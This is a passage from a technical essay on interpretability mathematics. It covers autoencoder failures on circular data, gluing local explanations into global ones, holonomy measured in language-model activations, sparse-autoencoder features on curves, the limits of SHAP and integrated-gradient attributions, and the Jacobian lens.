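Kvalheim and Sontag (2024), in *Why should autoencoders work?*, show that this obstruction hardly affects most of the data. The autoencoder can cut the circle at one point and lay it out along the line. Near the cut, it has to go from one end of the line back to the other, so it fails in a short arc there. They prove that both the length of this arc and the error outside it can be made as small as desired. The arc can also avoid any finite training set, so a network could reconstruct all its training data accurately and still fail on the arc.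 The same holds for data on more general manifolds, as long as the network encodes each point with as many numbers as the manifold has dimensions.

For a manifold without edges, however, Kvalheim and Sontag prove that an autoencoder's largest error is at least the manifold's reach, which is the largest distance from the manifold within which every point has a unique nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because all its points are equally near the centre, so some input on the circle must have an error of at least 1. An autoencoder that always returned the centre would have a largest error of exactly 1.

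Limiting the network's steepness gives the arc a minimum length. If the output never changes more than L times as fast as the input, the error falls at a rate of at most L + 1 with distance from the worst point. For L = 1,000, the error exceeds 0.01 on an arc of length at least 2 × 0.99/1,001, or about 0.002. That is 0.03% of the circle, and 1,000 random test points would all miss an arc of that length about 73% of the time.

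As with model B, ordinary testing could easily miss the failure. But here an inspector who knows that the data form a circle can prove that the failure exists without running any tests. Where the failure occurs depends on training. When Kvalheim and Sontag trained an autoencoder on two interlocking circles, the learning algorithm determined where the circles were cut open, and repeated runs gave different results.

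## Joining explanations that each hold on part of the inputs

Researchers usually explain a network on one kind of input at a time, such as news articles or Python code. To explain the whole network, they could cover its inputs with overlapping regions, explain the network on each region, check that the explanations agree on the overlaps, and combine them. Mathematicians have studied when many kinds of local information can be combined this way, and in 2026 several researchers applied this mathematics to neural networks.

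### Separation and gluing

If the inputs range from 0 to 10, two regions can cover them, such as U from 0 to 6 and V from 4 to 10. A presheaf specifies which explanations are possible on each region and how to restrict an explanation to a smaller region. If the explanations are functions, restricting one means ignoring the inputs outside the smaller region.

A presheaf has the separation property if any two explanations of the whole that agree on every region are the same. It has the gluing property if explanations of the regions that agree on all overlaps always come from an explanation of the whole. A sheaf is a presheaf that has both properties for every way of covering the inputs.

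Functions form a sheaf, so if functions defined on parts that together cover the domain agree wherever the parts overlap, exactly one function on the whole domain matches them all. For example, the formula x on U and model B's formula on V agree on the overlap from 4 to 6, and model B is the only function on the whole domain that matches both.

Gluing can fail if we accept only simple explanations. Consider a model whose output rises from 0 to 2 with slope 1, stays at 2 until x = 8, and then rises with slope 1 again. The formula min(x, 2) describes it on U, and 2 + ReLU(x − 8) describes it on V. Each formula has one crease, and both equal 2 on the overlap, but any function that matches the first on U and the second on V has two creases. If we allow explanations only one crease, we can therefore explain the model on each region separately but not on both together.

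Separation can fail when an explanation relates distant inputs. Suppose an explanation is a list of pairs of inputs that receive the same output. Adding the pair (1, 9) doesn't change the list's restriction to U or V, because neither region contains both 1 and 9.

### Approximate explanations

In the seminar slides *Gluing Explanations in Projective Interpretability*, Wang (2026) defines an explanation as a simpler system that matches the model after translation. One map translates the model's inputs by grouping them into categories that matter to the interpreter, and another groups its outputs. Translating an input and then running the simpler system must give the same result as running the model on that input and then translating its output.

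Suppose a model turns a whole number x into 3x + 1, and the interpreter only cares whether numbers are odd or even. The explanation is "swap odd and even". The model turns 4 into 13, which is odd, and the explanation turns "even" into "odd", so the two match. If the model has an internal state, such as a running score, a third map translates its states, and the translated states must also match the explanation's states after every step.

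The translations could come from probes, which compute a score for a concept, such as truthfulness, from a model's activations. Since probes make errors, Wang also defines ε-explanations, for which the two routes may differ by up to ε.

This tolerance creates a new difficulty. Suppose that three regions each contain one input, and that the interpreter's categories treat all three inputs as the same. An explanation of the whole must then give them a single output. Let the model's outputs be the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1:

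(0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866).

At a tolerance of 0.55, any two regions can share an explanation, because the midpoint between two corners is 0.5 from each. All three regions cannot share one, because even the best point, the triangle's centre, is 1/√3 (about 0.577) from each corner.

Checking three regions at a time would have revealed the problem. Wang derives the number of regions to check from Helly's theorem of 1923. In k dimensions, if every k + 1 sets in a finite family of convex sets have a point in common, then some point lies in all the sets. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Here the sets are the balls of radius ε around the model's outputs, and a shared output must lie in all of them. The result applies to explanations without internal state whose possible outputs form a closed convex set.

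| Output of the explanation | Regions to check together |
|---|---|
| An exact label | 2 |
| One number | 2 |
| Probabilities for k classes | k |
| k numbers | k + 1 |

For a classifier with ten classes, the theorem requires checking every group of ten regions. With 100 regions, there are about 17 trillion such groups, compared with 4,950 pairs. For a language model that gives probabilities to 100,000 tokens, the theorem is no help unless there are more than 100,000 regions. It would be easier to look directly for an output that suits all the regions, which is a standard optimisation problem. Wang also notes that the theorem does not guarantee a continuous explanation, so its output could jump between neighbouring inputs.

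Checking only pairs still bounds the error of a combined explanation. By Jung's theorem, if every two points fit in a ball of radius ε, then all of them fit in a ball of radius √2·ε, whatever the number of dimensions. If ordinary distance is the right measure of error, someone who has checked every pair at a tolerance of 0.1 can therefore claim a combined explanation at a tolerance of about 0.142.

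### The sentiment accumulator

Wang's other example is a sentiment classifier that keeps a score of 0, 1, 2 or 3. Each positive word raises the score by one and each negative word lowers it by one, but the score never goes below 0 or above 3. Scores of 0 and 1 mean "negative", and scores of 2 and 3 mean "positive". The two regions cover scores 0 to 2 and 1 to 3.

Wang gives each region an explanation with two states and argues that these explanations agree on the overlap, but that any explanation of the whole needs all four states. It does need four, because we can't merge any two of them. If we merge 0 and 1 into one "negative" state, we can't say what a positive word does, because it takes 0 to 1, which is still negative, but 1 to 2, which is positive. Merging 2 and 3 causes the same problem with negative words, and we can't merge states with different labels either.

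But the conflict between 0 and 1 already occurs inside the first region, so two states are not enough to predict every step there. Predicting every step within either region takes three states. The example still works with this correction, because each region has a three-state explanation, the two explanations agree on the overlap, and the whole has no three-state explanation.

Whether two explanations agree also depends on what we compare. Wang distinguishes having the same internal states and transitions from only producing the same outputs. Each standard of comparison gives a different presheaf, and gluing may succeed for one and fail for another. Wang leaves open how often gluing fails in real models.

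### An atlas of Llama's activations

In *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, Javidnia (2026) tried to measure such failures in Llama 3.2 3B. Javidnia built an atlas of charts, each describing a layer in a limited range of contexts, and measured how badly neighbouring charts fit together. Interpretability researchers often look instead for a single dictionary of features that describes the layer in every context.

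Javidnia first runs Wikipedia articles, other web pages and computer code through the model and records about 200,000 activation vectors from layer 16, each with 3,072 entries. A clustering algorithm sorts these vectors into 128 groups, which serve as charts. For each chart, Javidnia keeps the 32 directions along which its vectors vary most, so each vector has 32 coordinates in that chart.

Two neighbouring charts overlap in the vectors whose two nearest cluster centres are the centres of those charts. Each of these vectors has coordinates in both charts. Javidnia fits the linear map that best converts one set of coordinates into the other and keeps only its rotation (which may include a reflection), called the transport between the charts.

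Javidnia then looks for three obstructions to a single global description. Jamming occurs inside one chart, when more features are active than there are directions to keep them apart. If k vectors of length 1 lie in r dimensions, the squares of their overlaps, added up over all ordered pairs, come to at least

k²/r − k.

For three vectors in a plane, the bound is 1.5, so they cannot all be perpendicular. Javidnia applies a weighted version of this bound to groups of features that jointly matter for predicting the next token, and finds that the minimum interference is positive in 35 of the 40 charts tested. The jamming index, a rougher measure, is the average number of active features divided by the effective number of directions to which the model's prediction is sensitive.

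Shearing is a mismatch between two charts. To measure it, Javidnia compares the transport with a second rotation, which depends only on the charts' chosen directions and is a proxy for which directions correspond. The score is 0 if the two rotations are the same and 1 if they are opposite. Over 173 links between charts, it has an average of 0.20 and a maximum of 0.37.

Holonomy is the mismatch left after going around a loop of charts. Suppose three charts form a loop, and the mismatch at each link is a 30° turn in the same direction. We can turn the axes of two charts to remove two of the mismatches, but the third then becomes 90°, because no choice of axes removes the total. Javidnia proves a general version of this and uses it to find the loops. The largest connected part of the atlas has 90 charts and 173 links. Connecting 90 charts without loops takes 89 links, so each of the other 84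 closes one loop.

If h is the total rotation around a loop and I is the rotation that changes nothing, the holonomy score is

‖h − I‖ / √(2 × 32),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 0 for no rotation and close to 1 for a typical random one. Its average over the 84 loops is 0.554, which is what we would get from turning every direction by about 46°.

Javidnia repeated the measurements on two other models of similar size.

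| | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts with certified interference | 35 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Correlation of jamming index with interference | 0.63 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Median shearing | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Mean holonomy | 0.554 | 0.690 | 0.546 |

The jamming index tracks interference in Llama but not in the other two models. Mean holonomy is more consistent. In Llama, it stays between 0.537 and 0.576 when Javidnia changes the number of charts from 64 to 256 or the number of directions from 32 to 16. It varies more with depth, falling from 0.668 at layer 4 to 0.430 at layer 12, then rising to 0.607 at layer 20.

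### What the holonomy scores measure

As a control, Javidnia replaced each chart's 32 directions with random ones. Mean holonomy rose from 0.554 to 1.002 and median shearing from 0.206 to 0.644, so the scores depend on using directions from the data. But because the random directions raised the scores, this control cannot show that the real model's holonomy exceeds what estimation errors would produce. A better control would use artificial activations with no path dependence but the same number of samples and similar noise.

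Poor transport estimates seem to contribute to the holonomy. When Javidnia kept only the links with the most reliable transports, mean holonomy fell to 0.456, although only 17 loops remained.

The holonomy scores may also add little information to the shearing scores. Multiplying four rotations in unrelated directions, each as large as the median mismatch at a link, gives a holonomy score of about 0.55. So we would expect scores like Javidnia's from loops of about four links even if the mismatches had no pattern.

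The formula also multiplies the mismatches around a loop as if they all used the same coordinates, but each uses those of a different chart. Javidnia defines the mismatch at a link as the transport from one chart to the next followed by the proxy rotation back, which makes it a rotation in the first chart's coordinates. As a result, reversing the sign of one of a chart's directions, which is an arbitrary choice, can change the score. Javidnia's proof that the score doesn't depend on such choices assumes instead that each mismatch leads from one chart to the next.

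Javidnia acknowledges that the results depend on the chosen proxy, that the transports are only linear, and that nonzero holonomy does not prove that the underlying space has an unusual topology. All the charts describe vectors in the same 3,072-dimensional space. If every chart kept all 3,072 directions and had enough vectors for the fit, the transport and the proxy would both be the exact change of axes, and shearing and holonomy would be zero. The scores measure how badly several 32-dimensional summaries fit together, which matters to anyone using such summaries, but they don't show that the model's own representation is inconsistent.

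### Other measurements around loops

Javidnia's results are recent, and the two most similar studies measure different things, so neither is a replication.

In *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy*, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) follow loops of inputs through small image classifiers. They place 12 points on a small circle around an image, find the rotation that best aligns the network's features near each point with those near the next, and multiply the rotations to get the holonomy. They report that holonomy grows with the size of the circle and correlates with how well a classifier withstands altered images.

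As Sevetlidis and Pavlidis describe the procedure, however, both sides of each alignment use the same feature vectors with the same centre, so the best rotation is no rotation. They use this fact to prove that affine layers have zero holonomy, but the argument applies to every layer. When they varied the settings, the score changed by a few times 10⁻⁷, and they estimate the rounding error at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷. Unless their code differs from the description, their results could be mostly rounding error.

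In *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, Grant and Wang (2026) build their loops from paraphrases. (This is Peng Wang; Paul Wang wrote the slides on gluing.) Each loop is a square whose corners are a sentence and its paraphrase at one layer and the same two sentences at the next layer. Grant and Wang test whether going to the next layer and then to the paraphrase gives the same result as going to the paraphrase first. Their measure, harmonic mass, is the share of the measured differences that does not cancel around these squares. With two layers, random data would give about 0.25.

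Among six language models, harmonic mass ranges from 0.0001 in Mistral 7B to 0.079 in Llama 2 7B. Grant and Wang added random vectors to the models' activations and tested how many facts the models still recalled. Mistral retained 39.4% and Llama 2 retained 4.2%, and the order of all six models by harmonic mass was nearly the same as their order by fragility. But this match depends on measuring harmonic mass with two layers. With 16 layers, Qwen 2.5 7B has the highest harmonic mass, 0.096, although it retained 34.3% of the facts, and Llama 2's falls to 0.028.

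Grant and Wang also found some evidence that comparing more than two explanations at a time helps. They looked for directions in the activations that stay stable when the wording changes, and used them to retrieve facts. Retrieval was 6.5 percentage points better when they compared all the paraphrases of a fact together than when they compared them in separate pairs. The loops made no difference to this result.

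### The steps of a computation always join

A network's computing rules are also a kind of local description, since each relates only neighbouring quantities. *Neural Networks as Local-to-Global Computations* (Bosca and Ghrist, 2026) proves that in a feedforward ReLU network, where information passes from layer to layer without loops, these rules can always all be satisfied at once.

A network with one hidden neuron shows how the proof works. Let the input be x = 3, and let the rules be

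z = 2x − 4, a = ReLU(z), y = 5a + 1.

Suppose first that the neuron is on, so that a = z. The rules then become three linear equations:

z = 2, a − z = 0, y − 5a = 1.

Each equation introduces one new unknown with coefficient 1, so we can solve them in order and get z = 2, a = 2 and y = 11. In matrix form, the unknowns' coefficients form a triangular matrix with ones on the diagonal. Its determinant is therefore 1, so there is exactly one solution, whatever the weights are.

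If we suppose instead that the neuron is off, the equations give a = 0 and y = 1. But they also give z = 2, which would switch the neuron on and contradict the supposition. Bosca and Ghrist show that the same reasoning works for any number of layers and neurons. For each input, exactly one set of values satisfies every rule, and these are the values the network computes in an ordinary run, or forward pass.

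They also prove that the network can reach these values from any starting point if each value keeps adjusting to reduce its disagreement with its neighbours. The adjustment works in both directions, so fixing a hidden value also affects earlier ones. If we fix a = 5 and x = 3 in the example, the first rule pulls z towards 2 and the second pulls it towards 5. It settles at 3.5, where neither rule holds exactly.

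So the exact rules never obstruct each other, and a conflict appears only when we impose a value that the network did not compute. The obstructions to gluing explanations arise in a similar way. Three different outputs had to share one value in the triangle, and four scores had to fit into three states in the sentiment accumulator. These conflicts come from simplifying the model, so an explanation as complicated as the model itself would avoid them. But Bosca and Ghrist's theorem concerns one input at a time, so it doesn't help with questions such as what the network's largest output is.

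### Features that cover patches of a curve

Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, have found a practical example of this kind of local explanation in sparse autoencoders, which are among the most popular tools for finding features in a language model. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then label each direction, or feature, according to the texts that activate it.

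This approach works best if each concept corresponds to one direction. But *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) shows that some concepts in Llama 3.1 8B lie along curves or curved surfaces. The activations for the days of the week form a loop, for example, and moving an activation gradually from Wednesday's position to Thursday's changes the model's predictions smoothly.

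We can describe such a curve with straight directions in different ways. On a circle of radius 1, two perpendicular directions are enough to give every point two coordinates. Or we could use twelve directions, spaced like the hours on a clock, and describe each point by the nearest one, with an error of at most 0.26. Bhalla and colleagues call the first method capture and the second shattering. With shattering, each feature covers a patch of the circle, and we can't tell from any one feature that the patches form a circle.

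In experiments with artificial data, the number of features that could be active at once determined how the autoencoder represented the shapes. The autoencoder shattered them when this number was low and captured them when it was moderate. When the number was high, many redundant features covered overlapping patches, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* tested five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution. Adding features kept improving the reconstruction of a curve well beyond the number of dimensions the curve needs. Along the curve for years, some features respond to the final digit, so they become active once every ten years, while others respond to the decade. Along the curve for temperature, a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" covers one end and a feature for extreme heat covers the other.

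Someone who knows about temperature could guess that these two features belong together, but other cases are harder to guess. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The labels of the curve's features include words beginning with "Hor", words related to absorption, legal terms such as "Petitioner", and human evolutionary history. Each label describes the texts that activate one feature, but none is about rhyme.

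To reassemble the patches, Bhalla and colleagues record which features are active for each activation vector and fit an Ising model, a statistical model from physics that gives every pair of features a coupling. After allowing for how often each feature is active and for its links to the other features, the coupling is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. They then group features with strong couplings of either sign. Negative couplings matter because two patches at opposite ends of a curve are rarely active together. Finally, they look at the activations within the space spanned by the group's directions, where the whole curve should be visible.

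Comparing the features' directions would not have worked as well, because features that cover different parts of a curve can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity between features, using three features each for colours, days and temperatures. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure of how often features are active together both separated the three concepts clearly, but similarity of direction did not.

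When they applied the method without specifying which concepts to look for, it recovered the structures for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a structure they had not known about, which encodes how uncertain a scientific measurement is. But they describe the method as unreliable, because a feature that covers patches of several curves can disrupt the grouping. They call it a workaround to use until someone develops tools that look for curved structures directly.

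## Adding up local attributions

Bhalla and colleagues had to work out which local features belonged together before they could see a curve. A more common way to get from single inputs to a whole model is to give every input feature a score, called an attribution, at each input, then add the scores up, average them or rank the features by them. If a model scores loan applications, the attributions for one applicant's score might be 0.3 for income and −0.1 for existing debt.

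### Sums that come out exactly

Integrated gradients is an attribution method that compares an input x with a baseline b, such as an all-black image. It moves in a straight line from b to x and adds up the gradient along the way. The attribution of feature j is

φⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂ⱼf(b + α(x − b)) dα,

where ∂ⱼf is the rate at which the output changes with feature j. The attributions of all the features add up to f(x) − f(b), because the fundamental theorem of calculus applies to this path as it does to any other.

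For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the derivative in x₁ is x₂, which rises from 0 to 1 along the path, so x₁ gets an attribution of ½. By symmetry, x₂ also gets ½. With the baseline (0, 1), x₂ no longer changes, so x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. In both cases the attributions sum to 1, the exact difference in output, but the baseline changes how that sum is divided between the inputs.

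Averages of local descriptions can also be exactly right if the model's form is simple enough. Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025), which Golden co-wrote, applies Jacobians to networks that predict a trait from a genotype in simulated data. The networks use ReLU or a close variant and have no added constants, so the Jacobian at each genotype reproduces the output there. Averaging the Jacobians over all the test data accurately recovered the additive effect of each locus (a position in the genome). For each pair of loci, averaging the Jacobian over all possible genotype combinations recovered the strength of the interaction with high fidelity.

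A formula with two loci shows why this can work. Code the two variants at each locus as −1 and 1, and let the trait be

f = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + bx₁x₂.

The derivative in x₁ is a₁ + b when x₂ = 1 and a₁ − b when x₂ = −1. If these are 2.5 and 1.5, their average gives the additive effect, a₁ = 2, and half their difference gives the interaction, b = 0.5. With 100 loci, there are 4,950 pairs and four combinations per pair, so 19,800 combinations to examine, compared with about 10³⁰ complete genotypes. This saving is possible only if each interaction involves just two loci. If a third locus changes how two others interact, no single number describes the pair.

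We could also get b without any derivatives, from

[f(1, 1) − f(1, −1) − f(−1, 1) + f(−1, −1)] / 4.

This is safer in principle because no genotype lies between −1 and 1, so the training data constrain the network's outputs at those two values but not its slope there.

### When averages cancel

The product x₁x₂ also shows how averaging can fail. When both inputs range from −1 to 1, the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, whose positive and negative values cancel, so its average over the square is zero. The same is true of the derivative with respect to x₂. Ranking features by average derivative would therefore place x₁ and x₂ level with a feature the model ignores, even though the output depends only on x₁ and x₂.

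Averaging the absolute value of the derivative gives ½ for each feature, which shows that they matter. But x₁ also gets ½ in the model f = x₁/2, where raising x₁ always raises the output, whereas in the product it lowers the output half the time.

Models A and B from the first section show that the choice of summary matters a great deal. Each row of the table summarises the slopes over the whole domain from 0 to 10.

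| Summary of the slopes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1 |
| Average size, ignoring signs | 1 | 1.998 |
| Average square | 1 | 501 |
| Largest size | 1 | 501 |

The average slope is the total rise divided by the distance, so a spike that goes up and comes back down doesn't affect it. The other three rows differ between the models, but only when computed over every input. An inspector who tests only a sample can miss the spike and get 1 in every row for both models.

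SHAP, another popular method, has a similar problem with signs. It starts with every feature drawn at random from a baseline distribution, usually the training data, and sets the features to their actual values one at a time. A feature's SHAP value is the average change in output when that feature is set, over all possible orders. For x₁x₂ with a uniform baseline, setting x₁ first changes the average output by 0, and setting it second changes it by x₁x₂, so its SHAP value is x₁x₂/2, which averages to zero over the square.

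Signed SHAP values always cancel in this way when summed over all features, because at each input they add up to the output minus the average output, and that difference averages to zero for every model. People who rank features by SHAP therefore usually average the absolute values, which gives 0.125 for each feature of the product.

### What an attribution at one input can hide

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, found a more basic problem that arises before any averaging. People often take a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and an attribution near zero to mean that the feature has no effect. The paper cites a study of cancer drug trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values (the quantities SHAP computes) that certain entry criteria had no effect on the trials' survival results.

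Even model A is a counterexample to the first belief. At x = 3, with a uniform baseline from 0 to 10, the SHAP value of x is 3 − 5 = −2, although raising x always raises the output. Integrated gradients can fail in the same way. For model B at x = 7.005, with a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives x an attribution of 9.505, although the slope there is −499.

The theorems apply to every attribution method with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have:

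- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over the baseline distribution.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

To see how the proof works, take the tent function T from model B and let

f(x) = x − 10T((x − 7)/2).

This function, f, equals x from 0 to 5 and from 9 to 10, and dips to −3 at x = 7. The dip lowers its average from 5 to 3. By completeness, the attribution at x = 3 is f(3) minus the average, or 3 − 3 = 0. Now let g(x) = 6 − f(x). Its average and its value at x = 3 are also 3, so its attribution there is 0 too, even though f has slope 1 near x = 3 and g has slope −1.

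Bilodeau and colleagues show that this is possible for any two behaviours near the input and any attribution. They keep the chosen behaviour in a neighbourhood of the input and adjust the model elsewhere until its average over the baseline gives the chosen attribution. With many features, they let the model depend only on the one in question, and linearity reduces the problem to one feature.

The proof assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood, which it almost always does, and that the model class contains every function with the chosen behaviour near the input and two linear pieces elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks meet this second condition if the chosen behaviour is piecewise linear. The condition fails for linear models, whose attributions are reliable.

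Suppose someone uses a rule based on attributions to decide whether a model is rising or falling near an input. Since f and g have the same attribution, the rule must treat both the same way. If it correctly calls f rising 80% of the time, it will also call g rising 80% of the time, and since g is falling, it will be right about g only 20% of the time. In the worst case, then, the success rates for rising and falling models add up to at most 100%, which is no better than guessing without looking at the model.

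Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes in a feature, the gradient perfectly distinguishes models that are sensitive to the feature from those that are much less so. SHAP and integrated gradients can fail however small the changes are, because they also depend on the model's behaviour far from the input.

### Tests on trained networks

A worst-case theorem could be irrelevant to the networks people train in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on two tasks. The first, algorithmic recourse, is to determine whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, which a rejected loan applicant might want to know. The second is to detect whether the output is sensitive to a feature that should not affect it, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

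The experiments used ten networks trained on each of five tables of data and three image collections, with 20 test examples per network. The right answers came from changing one feature of an example at a time, by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and running the network on 20 altered copies of the example. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient and two other local methods did much better on some of the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

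Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that it can be better to test the question directly by running the model many times. If the model's steepness has a known limit, an output change of a given size must span some minimum range of inputs, so enough random tests will probably find it. For ten features and a steepness of at most 1, they calculate that about 20,000 runs can detect when a 5% change in the features changes the output by more than 1%, with a success rate over 90% and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works for a small watermark but not for a whole image.

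The theorems concern the attributions at a single input, so they don't rule out global conclusions from attributions at many inputs. At x = 3.1, f has the attribution 0.1 and g has −0.1, so a second input is enough to tell the two apart. Completeness means that the attributions at every input determine the whole model up to a constant. But anyone who could collect all of these could also collect the outputs, which contain the same information and take less computation.

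### When it is safe to discard a feature

People also use average absolute SHAP values to decide which features to drop from a model. That decision can be badly wrong even if a feature's SHAP value is exactly zero for every person in the data.

Imagine two hospitals and four drugs. Hospital A uses only drugs 1 and 2, hospital B uses only drugs 3 and 4, and all four are equally common. A model gives these scores:

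| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Drug 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Drug 3 | −3 | 1 |
| Drug 4 | 3 | −1 |

Real patients score either 1 or −1, and the drug alone determines which. For a patient with drug 1 in hospital A, if we set the drug first, the average output changes from 0 to −1, the average of 1 and −3. If we set it second, the output changes from 0, the average for hospital A, to 1. The drug's SHAP value is the average of these two changes, −1 and 1, which is 0. It is also 0 for every other real patient, so SHAP gives all the credit to the hospital, even though knowing only the hospital doesn't help predict the score.

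The problem comes from combinations that never occur, such as drug 1 in hospital B. SHAP runs the model on them when it mixes features from different patients, but nobody computes SHAP values for them because no such patients exist. If we also compute SHAP values for these combinations, the drug's average absolute SHAP value rises from 0 to 1. We can do this by shuffling each column of the data independently before computing the SHAP values.

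A short proof for two features shows that this removes the problem. Suppose the first feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination of values. If that feature changes from a to b while the second stays fixed, its SHAP value changes by half the change in the output plus half the average of that change over all values of the second feature. The SHAP value must stay at zero, so the change in the output is minus the average change, whatever the second feature's value. Averaging over the second feature then shows that the average change equals minus itself. The average change is therefore zero, so the output does not change.

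Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg proved a general version of this in 2025, which also covers small but nonzero SHAP values. A small average still allows a large effect on rare inputs, so it does not justify discarding a feature when the worst case matters.

Attributions that come from somebody else are also hard to check. In 2024, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied auditors who look for inconsistencies in a model's decisions and the local explanations for them. They found that this can take an enormous number of queries, especially when there are many features. An explanation that covers a small region can only be tested against other inputs in that region. If each region contains a millionth of the data, then 1,000 random queries form about 500,000 pairs, and the expected number of pairs that share a region is only 0.5.

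### Reasons instead of scores

Logical explanations avoid some of these problems because they don't involve averages. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* defines sufficient reasons, which are sets of features whose values fix a prediction, and contrastive reasons, which are sets of features whose values we can change to alter the prediction while keeping the rest the same. A set is sufficient exactly when the features outside it do not form a contrastive reason.

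A global sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees the prediction at every input when those features are held at that input's values. The paper proves that such a set must share at least one feature with every contrastive reason at every input. Otherwise, some contrastive reason would lie outside the set, and some change to its features would change the prediction even with the set held fixed. The smallest global sufficient reason is therefore the smallest set that shares a feature with every local contrastive reason.

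The paper's example has three contrastive reasons, possibly from different inputs:

{1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}.

Its answer is {2, 4}, since feature 2 hits the first two sets and feature 4 hits the last two. No single feature hits all three. However, {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {2, 6} also hit all three sets with two features, even though the paper proves that the minimal global sufficient reason is unique.

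The example illustrates hitting sets, but no model that takes every combination of yes-or-no features as input can have exactly these contrastive reasons. Suppose that changing features 1 and 2 together changes a prediction, but changing either alone does not. After we change feature 1, changing feature 2 alone is enough, so {2} is a contrastive reason at the new input. For similar reasons, each of the other listed features is also a contrastive reason by itself at some input. The smallest global sufficient reason would then have to contain all six features.

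The same argument gives a simpler description of the global reason. It contains every feature that alters the prediction at some input when changed on its own. Here local facts add up to a global one, but only if the contrastive reasons come from all the inputs. If they come from a sample, any feature that matters only at inputs outside it will be missing.

Which kind of reason is harder to find depends on the model. The table gives the difficulty of finding the smallest sufficient reason.

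| Model | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Harder than for all inputs | Easier than for one input |

A small example shows why linear models are harder to explain globally. Suppose a model has four features with weights 7, 5, 3 and 1, and outputs yes when the weights of the features present add up to at least 11. If all four are present, the two heaviest are sufficient for a yes, because 7 + 5 = 12. We can find local reasons like this by sorting the features by weight.

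To find the global reason, we have to know whether the feature with weight 1 ever makes a difference. It does if some of the other weights add up to exactly 10, as 7 and 3 do. If we raised the threshold to 14, they would have to add up to 13, which is impossible, so the feature would never matter. With hundreds of large weights, finding such a combination is a well-known hard problem.

Decision trees reverse the difficulty, making it easier to check whether a feature ever matters than to explain one input with as few features as possible. For the first task, we can go through every pair of leaves (the endpoints where the tree gives its answer) and look for two with different answers that only this feature separates. For the second, we need the smallest set of features that rules out every leaf with a different answer, which is another smallest-hitting-set problem.

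Even the easier global task is difficult for neural networks. The table ranks it as easier only because searching for the best small set, while checking every possible completion, is harder still.

### Averaged Jacobians in language models

Researchers now also average Jacobians in large language models. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues developed one such method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced the results in July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*.

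At each position in a text, a language model keeps a vector of activations that every layer updates. After the last layer, a fixed matrix W turns this vector into a score for each token. Gurnee and colleagues ask how a small change to the vector at layer ℓ and position t would affect the final vectors at t and all later positions t′. They average the answers:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over texts and positions with t′ ≥ t.

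They use 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. Each text has 8,256 suitable pairs of positions, so one matrix J_ℓ summarises about 8.3 million Jacobians. To read an activation vector h, they multiply it by J_ℓ, rescale the result, multiply it by W and list the highest-scoring tokens.

Golden's detached Jacobian reproduces a model's output exactly, but only for one text. The Jacobian lens is less exact but uses the same matrix for every text. Gurnee and colleagues want some of the detail to cancel, because they are looking for the words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, rather than that activation's role in one text. But opposite effects also cancel, as they do for x₁x₂. If moving along some direction raises a word's score by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, the lens shows no effect.

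The lens is not meant to approximate the model's output either. Gurnee and colleagues found that it predicts the next token worse than the logit lens, an older method that applies W to h directly. They consider this an advantage because they want to find intermediate steps that don't appear in the model's output.

### Testing the Jacobian lens

A list of sensible words would be weak evidence on its own, so Gurnee and colleagues also changed the activations. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens gives "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When they swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

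The same kind of swap, repeated on 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, changed the answer as intended in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Another test used the same directions for several purposes, such as changing France to China in questions about capitals, languages and continents. These swaps worked in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 at double strength. They failed mostly where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly.

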